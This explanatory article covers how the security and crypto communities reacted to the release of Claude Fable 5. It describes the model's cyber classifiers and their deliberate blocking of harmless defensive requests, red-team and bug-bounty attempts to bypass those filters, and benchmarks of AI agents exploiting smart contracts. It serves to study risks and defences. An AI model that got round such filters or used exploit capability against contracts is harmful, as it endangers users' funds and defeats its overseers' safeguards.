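# How the security and cryptocurrency communities responded to the public release of Claude Fable 5

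## What did Anthropic release in June 2026, and who could use it?

The American company Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text and computer code. It was the first model open to everyone from what Anthropic calls its Mythos class. The company had previously kept these models from the public because they are so good at breaking into software. Fable 5 came with filters to limit this ability.

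After the release, founders of cryptocurrency projects warned that attacks on their services would soon become cheap, and told users to reduce their exposure. Many security professionals instead complained that the model's filters got in the way of defensive work. They also protested when a US government order made the model unavailable to everyone three days after launch.

### Software flaws, and programs that hold money

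A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could abuse. Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos-class model, found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

An exploit is working code that abuses a vulnerability. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be hard, since many flaws only cause a crash. Mythos Preview chained several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, into an exploit that gave an ordinary user account complete control of the machine.

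A patch is corrected code that closes a flaw. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, patched a 16-year-old flaw that the model had found in a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times. A patch protects only those who install it, so an application that contains an old copy of FFmpeg stays open to attack until its makers update it.

In cryptocurrency, such flaws can expose money directly. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) that holds and moves funds by fixed rules. For example, it might take a buyer's deposit and release it to the seller on a set date, without a bank. A DeFi (decentralized finance) protocol is a financial service that runs on smart contracts. People exchange tokens on Uniswap, and lend and borrow them on Aave. A break-in to most software is only a step toward something valuable,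 but a smart contract holds the funds itself. Its code is usually public, and nobody can normally reverse a transfer.

A fork is a copy of a protocol's code that somebody runs as a new project. SushiSwap, for example, started in 2020 as a fork of Uniswap. A fork inherits the original's flaws, and the copier may add more. An audit is a review of the code by outside specialists, usually before launch, and its findings apply only to the version they reviewed. For example, the team behind a new lending protocol might pay a security firm to spend some weeks looking for ways to withdraw more than one has deposited.

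### Why Anthropic held the first Mythos model back

Fortune reported the existence of the Mythos class of models in March 2026 after a data leak, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026), also in Fortune. On 7 April, Anthropic officially presented Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public. Instead, it gave access to the partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. These were eleven named companies and foundations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 after Anthropic added power, healthcare and communications organisations from 15 countries on 2 June.

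Anthropic argued that defenders should get access first. It reasoned that many flaws survive for years because few people have the expertise to find and exploit them, and that a model with that expertise would end the shortage for both attackers and defenders. It also expected similar capabilities to spread before long, possibly to people with no interest in deploying them safely. Anthropic later wrote in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that Glasswing had given defenders "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities". Some outsiders found the argument persuasive, including the software developer Simon Willison (2026), who wrote *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

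Anthropic said in April that it wanted to offer Mythos-class models to all its users once its filters could block the most dangerous outputs. The public release came nine weeks later. Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management for research, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

### One model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic released the new model in two versions. Fable 5, with filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, went to the public. Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filters lifted, went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Both versions have the same weights, the numbers a network learns in training that determine how it responds.

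Both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a piece of text a little shorter than the average English word). That was twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, but *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All* (Poireault, 2026) compared it with the $25 and $125 that Mythos Preview had cost. Having the model read a 200,000-token program once now cost $2 instead of $5. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests.

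The best guide to how much the filters withheld is the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 answers when Fable 5 is not allowed to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the launch, has results for both, with Mythos 5 running unfiltered.

| Task | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description of it | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
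| Cause a memory-safety crash in fully patched open-source software | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% |
| Write a working exploit for flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |

The two models are similarly good at reproducing a flaw that somebody has already described, but they differ greatly in turning a flaw into a working exploit, at least in the Firefox test, which left out some of the browser's other defences. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete high-risk cyber requests. That is roughly right about exploits but too strong about locating flaws.

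The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried an early version of Mythos 5 on simulated company networks. The model completed an attack on one network from start to finish in six out of ten attempts. The institute judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it is inside them. It cautioned that the simulations had no active defenders.

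### What happens to a cybersecurity request

Fable 5's filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they rate as risky. For cybersecurity they work in two stages, and a user of the Claude apps who trips them goes through roughly this sequence:

1. A probe screens all traffic. It is a small detector that works on the model's internal activations, the values the network computes as it processes text.
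2. If the probe flags an exchange, a second language model, trained for this one purpose, examines it. The two verdicts together settle whether to block.
3. On a block, Fable 5 stops, and the system runs the same request on Opus 4.8 in the same conversation. This is the fallback.
4. The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and the answer carries a label naming the model that wrote it.
5. The conversation stays on Opus. The user can switch back by hand, but the offending request is still in the conversation and may trip the filter again.

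The last two steps come from Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which now also covers a later version of the model. According to the page, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. This matters to anyone who gives the model large amounts of code. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a block pauses the conversation.

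Software companies that use Claude through its API got a different default. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), published on launch day, explained that a blocked API request returns a refusal with a category such as "cyber". The request goes to Opus 4.8 only if the developer has asked for that in the call. An automated tool whose developers missed this would get a refusal where they expected an answer.

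Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block some harmless requests (false positives). *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as one to look for vulnerabilities, which an attacker and a defender might phrase identically. They also block requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many defenders soon had requests blocked because of it.

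According to Anthropic, fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure averages over all users and all filtered subjects, including many people who never asked about security, so it doesn't show how often full-time security workers would trigger the filter. Anthropic's own testing hints that the rate could be much higher for them. On ExploitBench, a set of exploit-writing tasks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

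### What the launch tests covered

Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a set of offensive tasks in a mode that blocks outright, with no fallback, and reported that the classifiers kept the model from making any progress. Nobody in those runs tried to evade the filters, so the result only shows what happens when someone asks openly, which a determined attacker wouldn't do.

Other tests did involve evasion. A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Some bypasses work for only a single task, while a universal bypass opens up most or all offensive tasks. Anthropic worried far more about universal bypasses, since an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new one for each task.

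Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to get its models to complete a set of short, mostly simple offensive cyber tasks. It succeeded on 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with the older Opus 4.7, both running their standard filters. An outside partner also sent Fable 5 harmful single-turn requests, and the model complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 publicly known bypasses.

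Anthropic also ran bug bounties, contests that pay outsiders for successful attacks. Its launch post reports over 1,000 hours of testing and no universal bypass. According to the system card, those hours went into a public contest against Opus 4.8 fitted with similar filters. Contestants made about 100,000 attempts and found two bypasses, each of which worked for one task. Fable 5 itself was tested in a smaller private contest, where none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded. Contestants in both had no access to the programming interface, which ruled out heavily automated attacks. The results are decent evidence that the filters resist skilled people working by hand for a limited time, but weaker evidence that they would resist a well-funded group with its own tools.

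Professional testers got further. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, exploited a Firefox flaw using Opus 4.8 behind nearly the same filters, after five days adapting an approach it had developed against an earlier version. The UK AISI, which tested the final launch filters, got answers to single offensive-security questions within hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get several consecutive steps of an attack, but it could not reliably get a long task completed. Anthropic acknowledged this as progress towards a universal bypass, and the institute was still testing when the model went on sale.

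Anthropic had never promised perfect protection, so none of this contradicted its claims. It expected the classifiers to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts, and it counted on monitoring to catch anyone who got through later. Andrew Rubin, founder of the security firm Illumio, was unimpressed. He told Poireault that by adding guardrails, even the builders of such models were admitting that they don't fully trust where the capability leads. He also said that attackers would go after the capability itself.

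### Timeline, June to November 2026

- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners.
- 12 June: At 5:21 pm Eastern time Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, after the government had learned of a possible bypass. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer, as it announced in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).
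- 26 June: The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- 30 June: The government lifted the export controls.
- 1 July: Fable 5 came back worldwide with an additional classifier. Anthropic said that it blocked the reported bypass in over 99% of cases, and that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding.
- 1 September: Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the same base price. Some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, and Anthropic now let the model look for vulnerabilities in source code.
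- 6 October: Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply for models with looser filters, to three tiers of access. Glasswing members were to move into one of them.
- 9 November: The company released its current pair of models, which it presented in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The price fell to $8 and $40 per million tokens. On the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, cybersecurity requests that trip the filters still go to Opus 4.8.

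## What did crypto founders warn of, and what did they tell users to do?

A few cryptocurrency founders posted warnings about Fable 5 before its release on 9 June. Traders on prediction markets considered the release nearly certain, according to *Is Claude Fable 5 Crypto’s Next Big Security Nightmare?*, an article on the crypto news site Yellow. Omer Demirel, chief executive of the crypto project Floors Finance, predicted "doomsday for the internet". Billy Luedtke, chief executive of another project, Intuition, thought the release would make almost anything online "quite dangerous and scary for a bit". *Anthropic’s public Claude Fable release has crypto on edge*, published by Protos on release day, quotes both men.

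Luedtke expected the danger to pass, after which "the internet + crypto will enter a golden age of security". Anthropic similarly thought that AI would favour defenders in the long run but that "the transitional period will be fraught", according to Cryptocurrency & Blockchain News' *DeFi Users Warned to Revoke Approvals Before Anthropic’s Mythos AI Launches* (2026). The hope is that defenders will use the same models to find and fix old flaws until few are left for attackers to find. This is harder with smart contracts, because developers cannot change many of them after launch. When nobody can repair a contract, users are safe only once they have withdrawn their money. In June, for example, a thief took about $2.1 million through an unchangeable function in an old contract of Aztec Connect, a privacy service, according to the security firm Halborn's *Month in Review Top DeFi Hacks of June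 2026* (2026).

Around the time of the release, Cointelegraph reported that Simon Dedic, founder of the investment firm Moonrock Capital, had said the cost and skill needed to find flaws in smart contracts would drop "to basically zero". He expected attackers to go after unaudited protocols, replay known exploits on forks, and target projects previously too small to interest them. On 10 June, BeInCrypto's *Claude Fable 5* credited almost the same prediction, with "effectively zero" in place of "basically zero", to a white-hat hacker (one who breaks into systems to help their owners) known as MevenRekt. It's unclear who wrote it first, and the two reports may well describe one opinion.

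Also on 9 June, The DeFi Investor, an analyst who posts under that name on X, called Mythos "insanely good at finding severe vulnerabilities" and predicted a huge stress test for DeFi over the next few months. He cited Zcash, a cryptocurrency designed for private payments, in which a researcher using Claude Opus 4.8 had recently found a flaw that would have let an attacker create unlimited coins. The price of Zcash fell by more than 35% in a day.

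The market commentator The Milk Road, however, considered a serious hack unlikely, and Michael Egorov, founder of the exchange Curve Finance, thought much of the alarm was overblown.

### Why cheap attacks would threaten small projects

Dedic's three predictions all rest on the principle that an attack is worth trying if the chance of success multiplied by the money at stake exceeds the cost of trying. Suppose that a specialist charges $20,000 to search a protocol for flaws, and that one search in ten turns up a way to steal the funds. A successful search then costs $200,000 on average, so a thief would ignore any protocol that holds less. If a search costs $100 and the odds stay the same, the threshold falls to $1,000, and thousands of projects that nobody had bothered to attack become worth searching.

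Unaudited protocols would suffer first. An audit removes some of the easier flaws, so a search for flaws should succeed more often in unaudited code.

Forks are exposed for a different reason. When a thief attacks the original protocol, the transactions stay on the public blockchain, where anyone can study how the theft worked. The original team may patch the flaw while the people running a fork don't notice or have stopped maintaining it. An attacker then only has to find the forks and adapt the existing exploit. This takes much less skill than discovering a new flaw, and it was possible long before Fable 5. A better model might let attackers check every fork instead of the few that a person has time for.

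Defenders benefit from the low cost too. A small team that could never afford an audit could search its own code for $100 before launch. Dedic's prediction is therefore strongest for live code that nobody maintains.

### What a token approval allows

Between them, Dedic and The DeFi Investor gave users five pieces of advice:

- Revoke token approvals.
- Use only heavily audited applications.
- Spread funds over several wallets.
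- Withdraw funds from protocols.
- Move to fresh hardware wallets.

The first three appear in The DeFi Investor's post. BeInCrypto shared a similar list and told readers to act on it the same day.

A token approval is a standing permission that lets a smart contract move a user's tokens. Most tokens on Ethereum, the blockchain that hosts more DeFi than any other, follow a standard called ERC20. Each token has its own contract, which keeps one list of how many tokens every address owns and another of how many each owner lets other addresses spend. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, describe how a user then pays tokens into an application such as a lending protocol:

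1. The user sends a transaction to the token contract that calls its "approve" function. It names the lending protocol as a spender and sets a maximum amount.
2. The user sends a second transaction asking the protocol to take the deposit. The protocol calls the token contract's "transferFrom" function, which checks the amount against the approval and moves the tokens.

If the user approved more than the protocol took, the approval remains after the deposit, and the protocol can call "transferFrom" again a week or three years later without the user signing anything. The token contract checks only who is calling and whether the amount is within the limit.

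Every approval costs a network fee, so applications commonly ask for unlimited approval so that users don't have to pay repeatedly. All 22 applications that Wang and colleagues examined did this. The researchers also found that 60% of the 25.4 million approvals made on Ethereum up to July 2021 were unlimited. By their measure, 22% of users were at high risk of losing approved tokens. Only 0.2% of the user behaviours they traced followed the safe practice of approving only what a transaction needs and spending it promptly. These figures are five years old, and wallets may have improved since.

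Thieves have used approvals mainly by building malicious applications or by exploiting flaws in legitimate ones. In 2020, an application called UniCat attracted deposits of a token called UNI by promising high returns, then used a hidden function to take its users' UNI, including tokens they had never deposited. In February 2021, an attacker exploited a flaw in Furucombo, a legitimate application, to act in its name and take more than $15 million in tokens that users had approved. Dedic and The DeFi Investor were worried about cases like Furucombo, where someone finds a mistake in a contract that users had good reason to trust.

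### A worked example

A user might deposit 1,000 tokens in a lending protocol, keep another 20,000 of the same token in a wallet, and forget having given the protocol an unlimited approval. If an attacker finds a flaw in the protocol's contract, it may expose only the deposits or, like Furucombo's, also let the attacker spend what users have approved. The table gives the user's loss in each case.

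| Precaution taken beforehand | Loss if the flaw exposes deposits only | Loss if it also exposes approved tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 21,000 |
| Revoke the approval | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Withdraw the deposit to the same wallet | 0 | 21,000 |
| Revoke and withdraw | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the same wallet's keys on a hardware device | 1,000 | 21,000 |
| Move the 20,000 tokens to a new wallet | 1,000 | 1,000 |

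Revoking the approval protects up to 20,000 tokens in the user's wallet but leaves the 1,000 deposited tokens in the protocol. Withdrawing protects the deposit. But if the user withdraws without revoking, the tokens land in a wallet that the approval still covers, and an attacker who can use approvals can take all 21,000. So the two measures work best together.

Revoke.cash, a service for checking and cancelling approvals, describes a similar case involving users of a lending service called Fisclend. The team behind Fisclend first emptied the protocol of about $600,000 in deposits. Over the following months, it upgraded several of the contracts to versions with a backdoor that can take tokens from any wallet that once approved those contracts. A user who had already lost the 1,000 could lose the 20,000 as well, long after giving up on the project.

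A hardware wallet stores the private keys, the secret numbers that authorise transfers, away from the user's computer. It doesn't protect the user's funds in this example, because the attacker doesn't need the keys. Revoke.cash's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that hardware wallets don't protect against the abuse of approvals. *Revoke smart contracts and allowances*, by the hardware wallet manufacturer Trezor, tells customers to check their approvals regularly.

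The advice protects against the old approval because the wallet is "fresh". An approval covers one address, and a new wallet has a new address that has approved nothing. Moving the 20,000 tokens there protects them from the old approval, but a new wallet without special hardware would do that equally well.

### What else the advice covers

Hardware wallets help protect against key theft. Malware that gets onto a computer through a browser flaw can copy keys stored there, but it can't easily copy keys from a separate device. This protection is more relevant to the broader fears of Demirel and Luedtke, who were talking about the whole internet, than to flawed smart contracts.

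Even then, a hardware wallet signs whatever its owner confirms. In December 2021, attackers tampered with the website of Badger, a DeFi protocol, so that visitors who thought they were using the site as usual gave the attackers' addresses permission to move their tokens. Users lost about $120 million. A hardware wallet would have helped only those who read and understood the details on its screen.

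Revoking an approval means sending another transaction that sets it to zero. Disconnecting a wallet from a website leaves every approval in place, though many people think it revokes them. Coinbase, the American exchange, says in its help pages that revoking costs a network fee and that users can set a spending limit instead. If the user in the example had approved only 1,000 tokens, the deposit would have used up the approval and the other 20,000 would not have been at risk.

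Spreading funds over several wallets limits how much one mistake can cost. If a user split the 20,000 tokens evenly over four wallets and approved the protocol from only one, the approval would expose 5,000 tokens. Splitting the funds doesn't help if the user approves the same flawed contract from all four wallets, or keeps all four sets of keys on one infected laptop.

Using only heavily audited applications is sensible, but people in the business disagreed about how much it helps. The Block's *OpenZeppelin founder says he now considers 'all of DeFi' unsafe* (2026) reports that Manuel Aráoz, who co-founded one of the best-known smart contract auditing firms, called "all of DeFi" unsafe on 26 May, two weeks before the release. He said he was advising friends and family to leave even Aave, MakerDAO and Compound, which are among the most closely examined protocols. The DeFi Investor's advice,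 by contrast, would have left users' money in Aave. OpenZeppelin, where Aráoz no longer works, distanced itself from his comments and called the threat real but manageable, according to The Defiant's *OpenZeppelin Pushes Back After Ex-CTO Declares All of DeFi Unsafe*. As an auditing firm, it has an interest in saying so, though it may still be right.

None of the five measures helps much with the frauds that now catch most individual users. Revoke.cash's *Quarterly Update* (2026) for the first quarter reports that malicious approvals used to be the biggest threat to these users, but that scammers have since moved on to deceptive transactions, phishing advertisements and impersonation. Scammers also use address poisoning, in which they plant a lookalike address in a victim's transaction history and hope the victim will copy it when next sending money. The advice to act at once therefore carried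 a risk, because someone rushing to move everything to a new wallet is especially vulnerable to this trick.

Projects can also lose users' deposits when the contract has no flaw. DefiLlama (2026), which tracks money and thefts in DeFi, traced 45% of the dollar losses in the second quarter of 2026 to compromised keys or access controls. Only withdrawing a deposit protects it from a thief who has the project's own keys; revoking an approval does not. Withdrawal is therefore the most reliable of the five measures, but it also requires users to give up the most, because they lose the interest or service they deposited for.

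### Did users act on the warnings?

Protos based its claim that "crypto started to panic" on a few posts by founders and an analyst, and Yellow repeated the same posts a day later. The number of articles is therefore weak evidence of how many people were worried, and there seems to be no survey of whether users changed anything.

Withdrawals should reduce the total value locked, the dollar value of all deposits in DeFi protocols. According to DefiLlama, the total rose about 4%, from $71.9 billion around 8 June, the day before the release, to $74.9 billion a week later. Later in June it was back down to $71.7 billion. It had fallen much more sharply, by about 9%, in the week before the release, when a drop in the price of ether, Ethereum's own currency, cut the dollar value of many deposits.

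The total did reach a low just after the release. It was about $71 billion on 11 June, the lowest since February 2024 (Jaupi, 2026, *DeFi Enters a Reset as TVL Hits Lowest Level Since February 2024*). The three executives Jaupi interviewed blamed falling prices, earlier hacks and poor returns, and none mentioned Fable 5. One pointed out that Aave was paying around 2.3% on deposits of a dollar-linked token when US Treasury bills paid more than 4%.

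Falling prices alone could explain the low. Portals.fi's *DeFi TVL June 2026 Week 1* (2026) lists total deposits of $73.83 billion with ether at $1,772, and its *DeFi TVL June 2026 Week 2* (2026) lists $71.41 billion with ether at $1,663. Deposits thus lost 3.3% of their dollar value while ether lost 6.2%. If a little over half of the deposits moved with the price of ether, the total would have fallen that much without any withdrawals.

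After the theft from the crypto project KelpDAO in April, users withdrew a net $9 billion from Aave within days, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Hack Sparks $9 Billion Outflows From Top DeFi Lender* (2026). That equals about an eighth of all DeFi deposits on the eve of Fable 5's release. The totals for June show no withdrawals on that scale, although they could easily hide those of a few thousand cautious users with modest sums.

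Revocations would not affect the total, because they move no money. They are public transactions, so an analyst could count how many people set approvals to zero that week, but nobody seems to have published such a count. Revoke.cash would be well placed to notice a surge, but its second-quarter update, dated 30 June, gave no usage figures and mentioned no rush (Kalis, 2026, *Quarterly Update*). The update also announced a paid service that will revoke risky approvals automatically, which might suit users who ignore warnings like these.

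### The filters that the warnings passed over

The founders warned as if the release would give attackers the full hacking ability of the Mythos class, which the filters were meant to withhold. Reports that the public version would have "substantial guardrails" were circulating before launch, and both Protos and Cryptocurrency & Blockchain News mentioned them alongside the warnings.

BeInCrypto did consider the classifiers, and argued that they might let through requests to find flaws in smart contracts, because checking code in Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, resembles ordinary programming more than hacking. This is plausible, but BeInCrypto reported no test of it. Anthropic said the classifiers blocked even ambiguous requests to look for vulnerabilities, which suggests they would block these requests too.

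However, the filters did not fully answer the founders' warnings. SecurityWeek quotes Anthropic as expecting people "who could financially gain from cyberattacks" to try to get around them, and few targets offer attackers money as directly as a DeFi protocol. In The DeFi Investor's own example, the researcher who found the Zcash flaw had used Opus 4.8, the fallback model, which was already on sale. Filters on Fable 5 could not remove an ability that Opus 4.8 already offered. For the same reason, users who feared another flaw like the one in Zcash did not need to wait for Fable 5 before revoking their approvals.

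## Can AI models find and exploit flaws in smart contracts?

Michael Egorov, the founder of Curve Finance, doubted that Fable 5 would make smart contracts much easier to attack. His argument runs as follows:

1. The Mythos models became known for finding flaws in programs with millions of lines of code, such as browsers.
2. Smart contracts have only a few thousand lines.
3. People and ordinary AI models can already reason about that much code.
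4. A stronger model therefore adds little.

Egorov expected attackers to target operational security instead, by compromising keys or tampering with the outside code that DeFi websites load. Protos quoted him as calling such attacks "way less dangerous in true DeFi".

As a DeFi founder, he has an interest in calming people, but several groups' tests of AI models on smart contracts partly support him. Ordinary models could already attack some contracts before Fable 5 came out, though a Mythos-class model did better.

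### How big is a smart contract?

Egorov is roughly right about code size. *DeFiScreener* (2026) covers 207 attacks on DeFi protocols from 2017 to 2025. The code involved had 16,775 functions, or about 81 per attack. If each function has ten to twenty lines, that is about 800 to 1,600 lines per attack. Some contracts are far smaller. In *NM-0758 Mellow-SyncDepositQueue* (2025), Nethermind audited a 134-line deposit contract and found no issues.

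Short code can still be hard to reason about, because contracts depend on one another. A lending protocol might look up a token's price on an exchange, where a large trade can briefly distort it. The lending code may then work as its developers intended and still lend out far too much. Someone who read only the lending protocol's code could miss the problem. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced 23% of 541 real exploits to price sources that an attacker could distort.

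A codebase's size is also a poor guide to how many flaws a model will find. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in the data transfer tool curl, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The maintainers confirmed only one, of low severity, according to lead developer Daniel Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). People have been checking curl for decades, so a short contract that nobody has reviewed may well be an easier target.

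Egorov's argument also leaves out the larger programs that keep a blockchain running. In February 2026 the security firm Octane disclosed that its AI had found a serious bug in one such program, Nethermind's Ethereum client. CryptoSlate's *AI-assisted Zcash flaw exposes the supply integrity gap* reports that the bug could have stopped about 38% of Ethereum's validators from adding new blocks to the chain.

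### What could ordinary models already do?

If ordinary models can reason about smart contracts, as Egorov says, they can also help attack them, and this danger would have existed before Fable 5. The best evidence for this is SCONE-bench, a test that Xiao, Killian and colleagues published with Anthropic in December 2025.

The researchers collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025, leaving out thefts that relied on stolen keys or on tricking people. For each contract, they made a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at the time. They then gave the contract's source code to an AI agent, a model that can run programs and react to the results, and allowed it an hour to attack the contract. The agent started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, and to succeed it had to find a flaw and use it to gain at least 0.1 units.

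Ten models, with eight tries each, together broke 207 of the 405 contracts. This may overstate the models' skill, because their training data probably included public accounts of some of these thefts. The researchers therefore looked separately at 34 contracts that were robbed after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which their training data ends. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together broke 19 of these and took $4.6 million in simulated funds. Opus 4.5 alone broke 13 of the 20 that were robbed after its own cutoff. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the money, so the number of contracts broken is a better measure of skill than the dollar total.

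A real attacker has a harder task, because most contracts have no flaw worth exploiting. So the researchers also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 once each on 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. They chose contracts that launched on BNB Smart Chain, a rival to Ethereum, between April and October 2025 and had public source code, recent trading, and at least $1,000 available on exchanges.

Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. The GPT-5 runs cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which leaves an average profit of only $109 per flaw. Both were real flaws in live contracts. Four days after the agents found one of them, an attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. A white-hat hacker rescued the funds that the other flaw had exposed.

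### Why did other tests give different results?

In February 2026 OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which tests whether AI agents can find, fix and exploit flaws in smart contracts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), it contains 117 flaws from 40 audits, most of which were public competitions among auditors to find flaws. In the exploit task, agents attack contracts on a private blockchain, and a program checks whether they have drained the funds. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on this task, against 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. OpenAI cautioned that widely used contracts get much more scrutiny and may be harder to exploit.

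The auditing firm OpenZeppelin (2026) found two problems with the test. Most of the audits dated from 2024 and 2025, so the models had probably seen the answers in training. OpenAI had cut off web access during the test, but that doesn't stop a model from using what it has already memorised. OpenZeppelin also checked some of the newer audits and found at least four "high severity" flaws that nobody could exploit. One supposed attack needed a number to wrap around after falling below zero, which the version of Solidity used prevents automatically. OpenZeppelin sells audits and so competes with AI auditors, but its objections are specific enough for others to check.

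*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) avoided the memorisation problem by using 22 thefts that happened after the release of every model it tested. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade. But five agents failed in all 110 attempts to exploit the flaws, with up to six hours for each attempt. The agents spent most of their time reading code. Some gave up after several failed transactions, and others couldn't put the steps of an attack together.

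This contrasts sharply with SCONE-bench, where older models had exploited more than half of the recent contracts. Differences in set-up probably explain much of the gap. The SCONE-bench agents started with a large sum of money and had eight tries at each contract, while Peng and colleagues' agents had to obtain the tokens for an attack themselves. Giving agents that money isn't unreasonable, since a real thief can often borrow a very large sum for the length of a single transaction. But arranging such a loan is one of the steps that agents got wrong.

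In June 2026, Huang and colleagues got results in between. They switched off the models' safety filters where they could, told the agents each flaw's location and type, and scored each attack by the share of the real thief's profit that the agent took. GPT-5.5 scored 43.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3%. In a separate task, agents had to identify the flaw without hints, and the best score was 37.5%.

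Memorisation seems to have helped more with finding flaws than with exploiting them. On thefts from 2025 onwards, Opus 4.7's detection score fell from 36.3% to 20.9%, while its exploit score fell only from 44.9% to 38.8%. The drop for unfamiliar contracts may be larger. Huang and colleagues treat all of these thefts as later than every model's cutoff, which can't be quite right because OpenZeppelin puts the cutoff of Opus 4.6, another model in the test, at May 2025.

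On this evidence, Egorov was right that ordinary models could already work with code of this size. They were still unreliable, especially when they had to carry out a whole attack on an unfamiliar contract without help.

### How much did the Mythos class add?

A stronger model could improve on unreliable ones. On 22 May 2026, less than three weeks before the release of Fable 5, Anthropic researchers published *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026), which tested this by running an updated SCONE-bench on 12 exploits reported after 1 January 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff of any model tested.

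Mythos Preview broke all 12 contracts and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. No other model broke a contract called Makina in eight tries, and Opus 4.7 was the only other model to break one called Truebit. This counts against Egorov's conclusion, since the stronger model succeeded on small programs where others failed.

The test was small, though, and compared only Anthropic's own models on contracts known to be flawed. The 75% lead in money is also modest compared with the result of Anthropic's Firefox test, in which Mythos Preview wrote working exploits about eight times as often as Opus 4.8. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that Egorov was right to expect a smaller advantage in smart contracts than in browsers.

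There seem to be no published results on smart contracts for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The cyber tests in Anthropic's system card cover browsers, other ordinary software and simulated networks. In those tests Mythos 5 did only modestly better than Mythos Preview, so its advantage on contracts may also be modest. An attacker who couldn't evade Fable 5's filters would get only Opus 4.8. Cheng and colleagues didn't test that model because it came out six days after they published.

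If other companies sell equally capable models without filters, the filters only delay misuse. Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months.

### When does an attack on a small contract pay?

Dedic's warning about small projects depends on whether the chance of success times the funds at stake exceeds the cost of a search. The scan of 2,849 live contracts provides rough estimates of the chance and the cost. GPT-5 found two flaws, or about one per 1,425 searches, at $1.22 per search. At that rate, an attacker would spend about $1,740 for each success and would need to take at least that much to break even.

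The table applies the same success rate to two contracts. A thief could take $1,000 from one and $50,000 from the other. The larger sum is close to the median theft of $49,000 in Huang and colleagues' data. The first cost in the table is an arbitrary $100, and the second is what GPT-5 cost. The third is 70% lower, because Xiao and colleagues found that the tokens needed for a successful exploit had fallen by about that much over four generations of Claude models.

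| Cost of one search | Funds needed to break even | Average result per search, $1,000 contract | Average result per search, $50,000 contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | $142,450 | −$99.30 | −$64.90 |
| $1.22 | $1,738 | −$0.52 | +$33.88 |
| $0.36 | $513 | +$0.34 | +$34.74 |

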